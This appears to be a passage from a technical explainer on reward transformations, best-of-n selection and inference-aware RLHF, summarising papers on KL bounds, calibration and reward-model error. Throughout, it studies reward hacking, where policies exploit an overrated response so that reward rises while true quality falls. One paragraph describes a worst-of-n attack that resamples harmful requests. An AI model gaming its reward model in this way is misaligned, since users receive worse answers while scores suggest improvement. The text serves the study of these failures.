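The log-sigmoid prevented the near-total collapse that raw scores caused, but the policy still ended slightly worse than it began. During training, its reward kept rising while its win rate fell. The test was harsh because it used only one KL weight, 0.005, which is about a quarter of the smallest weight in Wang and colleagues' helpfulness runs with transformed rewards. The models and data also differed, so the result doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that the transformation can't replace an adequate KL penalty.

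The best method in the table was Fu and colleagues' own. It omits the logarithm, so the reward lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. They argue that extreme rewards destabilise the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. The sigmoid helped less with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has no critic, which fits this explanation. With GRPO, the win rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 52% on raw scores and about 62% with the sigmoid, while DPO reached about 74%. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid. Some of the benefit of bounded rewards therefore seems to come from steadier training.

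Fu and colleagues found direct evidence that very high scores are unreliable. The reward model's implied chance of beating the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 80%, but the relationship weakened beyond that. However, the sigmoid barely improved the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit was that quality stayed high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

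Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that if the reward model is accurate, the best bounded reward gives the maximum to responses above a threshold and zero to those below it, with a separate threshold for each prompt. In experiments that steered models while they generated text, a relaxed version of this reward won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average against each alternative.

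When the reward model is inaccurate, it matters a lot where the threshold is. If it falls between B and A in the egg example, A and C get the same reward, and C stays as rare relative to A as it was in the reference policy. If it falls between A and C, only C, the bad essay, gets any reward.

Where developers can check answers, they can combine a cap with a test of correctness. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a capped bonus for varied reasoning that goes only to correct answers, so a wrong answer gains nothing from being unusual. Open-ended dialogue rarely allows such a check, so the policy still depends on the reward model's ranking.

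## What does choosing the best of n answers do, and can training prepare for it?

Choosing the best of n answers makes high-scoring responses more likely by a calculable amount. A policy trained for this selection does somewhat better under best-of-n. Nagpal co-wrote a paper on each result. Both take the reward model's ranking as given, so neither removes reward hacking.

### What best-of-n samples from

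*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact probability that best-of-n returns each response. All the possible responses to a prompt can be placed on a line from 0 to 1, in order from lowest-scoring to highest, each taking up a length equal to its probability under the reference policy. Sampling a response is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n returns the response at the highest of n random points.

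All n points fall below a level t with probability tⁿ. Best-of-n therefore returns a response whose stretch runs from a to b with probability

bⁿ − aⁿ.

In the egg example without response C, the good answer A covers the range from 0.5 to 1, so best-of-4 returns it with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

If every response is very unlikely, as with long texts, the stretches shrink almost to points. A response at position u then becomes about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses this formula. Under best-of-4, the top response becomes four times as likely, and the median response becomes half as likely.

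### A formula that overstates the change

Many papers had used log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound.

The formula gives the KL divergence for the points on the line. Taking the highest of n points favours better responses, but it also favours points near the top of each response's stretch. The formula includes this second shift, even though it doesn't change the response the user sees, since every point in a stretch gives the same response.

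The paper's example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. This is a coin toss, and also the egg example without C. At n = 4 the better output has probability 15/16, and the true KL divergence is

(15/16) log(15/8) + (1/16) log(1/8) ≈ 0.459,

while the formula gives log 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.636.

| n | True KL | KL formula | True win rate | Win-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
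| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 0.719 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 | 0.750 | 0.941 |

The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.693, because selection can at most return the better output every time. The formula's value, however, keeps growing with n.

The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the sum of the squared response probabilities. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. With Google's Gemma 2 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", its error was already large at n = 20.

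Plots of win rate or reward against this formula, including those from Gao and colleagues' simulations, therefore made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was, because it achieved the same gains with a smaller move from the reference policy than the formula gives.

### How often best-of-n wins

The win rate of best-of-n against the reference policy is at most n/(n+1). Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy, and the opponent draws one. Without ties, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins one time in n + 1. Identical responses tie, which counts as half a win and lowers the win rate. In the coin example at n = 4, the win rate is (15/16) × 0.75 + (1/16) × 0.25, or 0.719, against a bound of 0.8.

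Best-of-n gets this win rate with a small KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues compare it with rewind-and-repeat, a method that keeps sampling until a response passes a score threshold. If a share w of responses passes, and ties are negligible, rewind-and-repeat has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence of log(1/w). At a KL divergence of 0.636, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time, while rewind-and-repeat wins about 74%. But rewind-and-repeat makes better use of computation. With an average of four samples, it wins 87.5% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.39.

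### A better estimate and two conjectures

The exact KL divergence requires the probability of every possible response, which nobody can list for a real language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only ε, the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n returned:

(1−ε)ⁿ [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] log([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

The new estimate treats the returned response as a single block at the top of the line and everything below it as finely divided. In the coin example at n = 4, it gives 0.499, much closer to the true 0.459 than the old formula's 0.636. The estimate never exceeds the old formula's value, but it can vary a lot between samples when the best response is rare, so researchers need to average it across samples.

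Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but there seems to be no published proof.

They also conjecture a limit on how efficient best-of-n can be, namely that a win rate of w requires a KL divergence of at least

log(w/(1−w)) + 1/w − 2.

This conjecture also seems to have no published proof or refutation, but a small example shows that it is false as stated. Suppose the worst response has probability 1/2 and three better ones have probability 1/6 each. Best-of-2 returns the four responses, from worst to best, with probabilities 9/36, 7/36, 9/36 and 11/36. Its win rate is 0.6435 and its KL divergence is 0.1433, but the conjecture requires at least 0.1446. The violation is tiny, so the curve may still be a good approximation.

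### When the reward model is wrong

All these guarantees define a win by the same reward model that selects the response, so they show that best-of-n is good at raising the score, but not that the score is right.

In the full egg example, suppose that raters put C, the rare essay that the reward model scores highest, in last place. By the reward model's ranking, best-of-n's win rate rises from 72% at n = 4 to 86% at n = 64. By the raters' ranking, it peaks at about 70% at n = 6 and falls to 40% at n = 64, which is worse than not selecting at all.

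Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad this can get. They measure how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy in true reward. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n,

where C is larger when the reference policy rarely produces the comparison policy's responses, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. More samples make it likelier that a good response is among them, which shrinks the C/n part. But best-of-n can also make a rare, overrated response up to n times as likely, which is why the other part grows.

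They also prove that the shortfall does grow this way in some cases, and that best-of-n can do worse than the best possible method even with the ideal n. In the worst case, cutting the reward model's error to an eighth reduces best-of-n's shortfall only to about a quarter of its original size, while the best possible method's shortfall falls to an eighth.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, increases a response's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores, so adding samples doesn't automatically increase its reliance on the reward model. They prove that the method's true reward never drops below a fixed level as n grows.

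In the tests on school mathematics problems, the answer was chosen from 8,192 generated by Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to answers taken without selection, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, so a better reward model mattered more here than a better selection rule.

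In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It might rise and then fall, but it might also keep rising, so the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result.

Because there is only one turning point, the best n is easy to find, and their algorithm HedgeTune looks for it. HedgeTune needs true reward scores for a sample of responses, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge. They also tune "soft" best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random but favours those with high scores. In one test, using a language model with only 1.4 billion parameters, they made the reward model wrong about just the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From around n = 50, the tuned soft version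 had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

Soft selection helps because its strength doesn't have to increase with n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on soft selection's shortfall. As n grows, the part of the bound due to limited sampling shrinks, while the part due to reward errors stays fixed.

### Training for one answer, serving the best of four

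RLHF normally trains a model to make a single response as good as possible. If developers then generate several responses and serve only the best, they have trained the model for the wrong goal.

Suppose one policy always gives an answer that beats 80% of the reference policy's answers. Another policy gives an answer that beats 95% of them on half its attempts and one that beats only 30% on the other half. With single responses, the steady policy wins 80% of comparisons against the reference and the variable one wins 62.5%. An answer that beats a share u of single reference answers beats the best of four with probability u⁴. So if every policy, including the reference, uses best-of-4, the steady policy wins 41% of the time and the variable one wins 76%.

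In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to maximize its win rate after selection. They prove that ordinary RLHF can find the best policy for this goal if it uses a suitably transformed reward. Their method has three steps.

1. Calibrate: for each training prompt, sample K responses from the reference policy and score them. A new response's calibrated reward u is the share of those K responses that it outscores, with ties counting as half.
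2. Transform: apply a function to u that suits the way developers will use the model.
3. Train: run RLHF with the transformed reward.

Calibration removes each prompt's arbitrary constant because the constant doesn't affect ranks. A policy's average calibrated reward is also its win rate against the reference policy. Using u itself as the reward is therefore the right choice when users will see a single response.

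With K = 100, there is a 95% probability that every calibrated reward for a given prompt is within about 0.14 of its true value. The typical error is smaller for top-ranked responses, about 0.02 at a true rank of 0.95. Under the transformation below, an error of 0.14 changes the reward by a factor of about four, and an error of 0.02 changes it by a factor of 1.2.

### Why best-of-4 needs a steep reward

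The exact transformation depends on the trained policy, which depends on the transformation, and solving for both is impractical for a real language model. But Balashankar and colleagues prove that if each response has a very low probability, the win rate and KL divergence depend on the transformation and not on the reward model or reference policy. They could therefore compare transformations on a toy model that outputs numbers between 0 and 1.

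For best-of-4, the slope of the ideal reward at rank u is

16 · F(u)³ · u³,

where F(u) is the share of the trained policy's responses with rank u or lower. A response matters only if it beats the policy's other three samples, which happens with probability F(u)³. Improving it then changes the result only if the reference policy's best of four is close to the same rank, and 4u³ is the density of that opponent. The remaining factor of 4 is there because any of the four samples could be the one selected.

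Before training, F(u) = u and the slope is 16u⁶, so an improvement at rank 0.9 is worth 34 times as much as the same improvement at rank 0.5. The function exp(10u) has a similar shape, with a slope 55 times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5, and in the toy model it did almost as well as a numerically optimised transformation. The gentler exp(5u) suited best-of-2. The plain rank u and its logarithm, which are optimal or nearly so for single responses, did worse in both cases.

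For safety, training should focus on improving the worst answers rather than the best. An attacker can send a harmful request many times and keep the worst answer, which Balashankar and colleagues call worst-of-n. If 5% of a model's answers to a request are harmful, an attacker with four tries gets at least one harmful answer 19% of the time. Making good answers better doesn't lower that chance. The transformation −exp(−10u) puts most of the reward on improving the lowest-ranked responses. Moving a response from rank 0 to 0.1 raises its reward by 0.63, while moving it from 0.5 to 1 raises it by less than 0.01.

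### What the training gained

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with PaLM 2 S as both the policy and the reward model, and the larger PaLM 2 M as the judge. The baselines included ordinary RLHF and three methods designed for the standard win rate. The table gives the largest gain over the best baseline.

| Task | Selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Best of 4 | up to 3% |
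| Reddit summaries | Best of 4 | up to 8% |
| Harmless dialogue | Worst of 4 | up to 5% |

The training doesn't seem to require knowing n exactly. In helpful dialogue, policies trained with exp(5u) and exp(10u) both beat the baselines at n = 2, 4 and 32. Calibration without a further transformation improved the ordinary win rate in both dialogue tasks and matched the best methods on summaries. Calibration took about 29% of total training time.

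The gains are modest compared with the judge's error rate. The judge matched human preferences in only 76.4% to 77.7% of pairs, although agreement between human raters is often no higher. The judge was also trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model, so the two may share errors.

### Does calibration reduce reward hacking?

Balashankar and colleagues say that calibrating rewards reduces reward hacking. To test this directly, they added "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the helpfulness data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the preferred responses in the harmlessness data. On test pairs where the rejected response had the phrase instead, the calibrated reward models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones, which suggests that they relied less on the phrase. They didn't train a policy on these rewards to see whether it would overuse the phrase.

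The result is also hard to explain. Accuracy on pairs depends only on how a model orders the two responses, and calibration, like the log-sigmoid, doesn't change that order. The improvement probably came from some other difference, such as how the calibrated models were trained, but the paper doesn't identify one.

In the egg example, calibration leaves the bad essay C in first place, with a rank of 0.995 compared with A's 0.743. The transformation for best-of-4 then makes C's reward about 12 times A's. Training a policy for best-of-n therefore puts the most weight on the highest-ranked responses, and an overrated answer will be among them. Huang and colleagues suggest designing the training and the selection rule together, since best-of-n may not be the best rule to train for.
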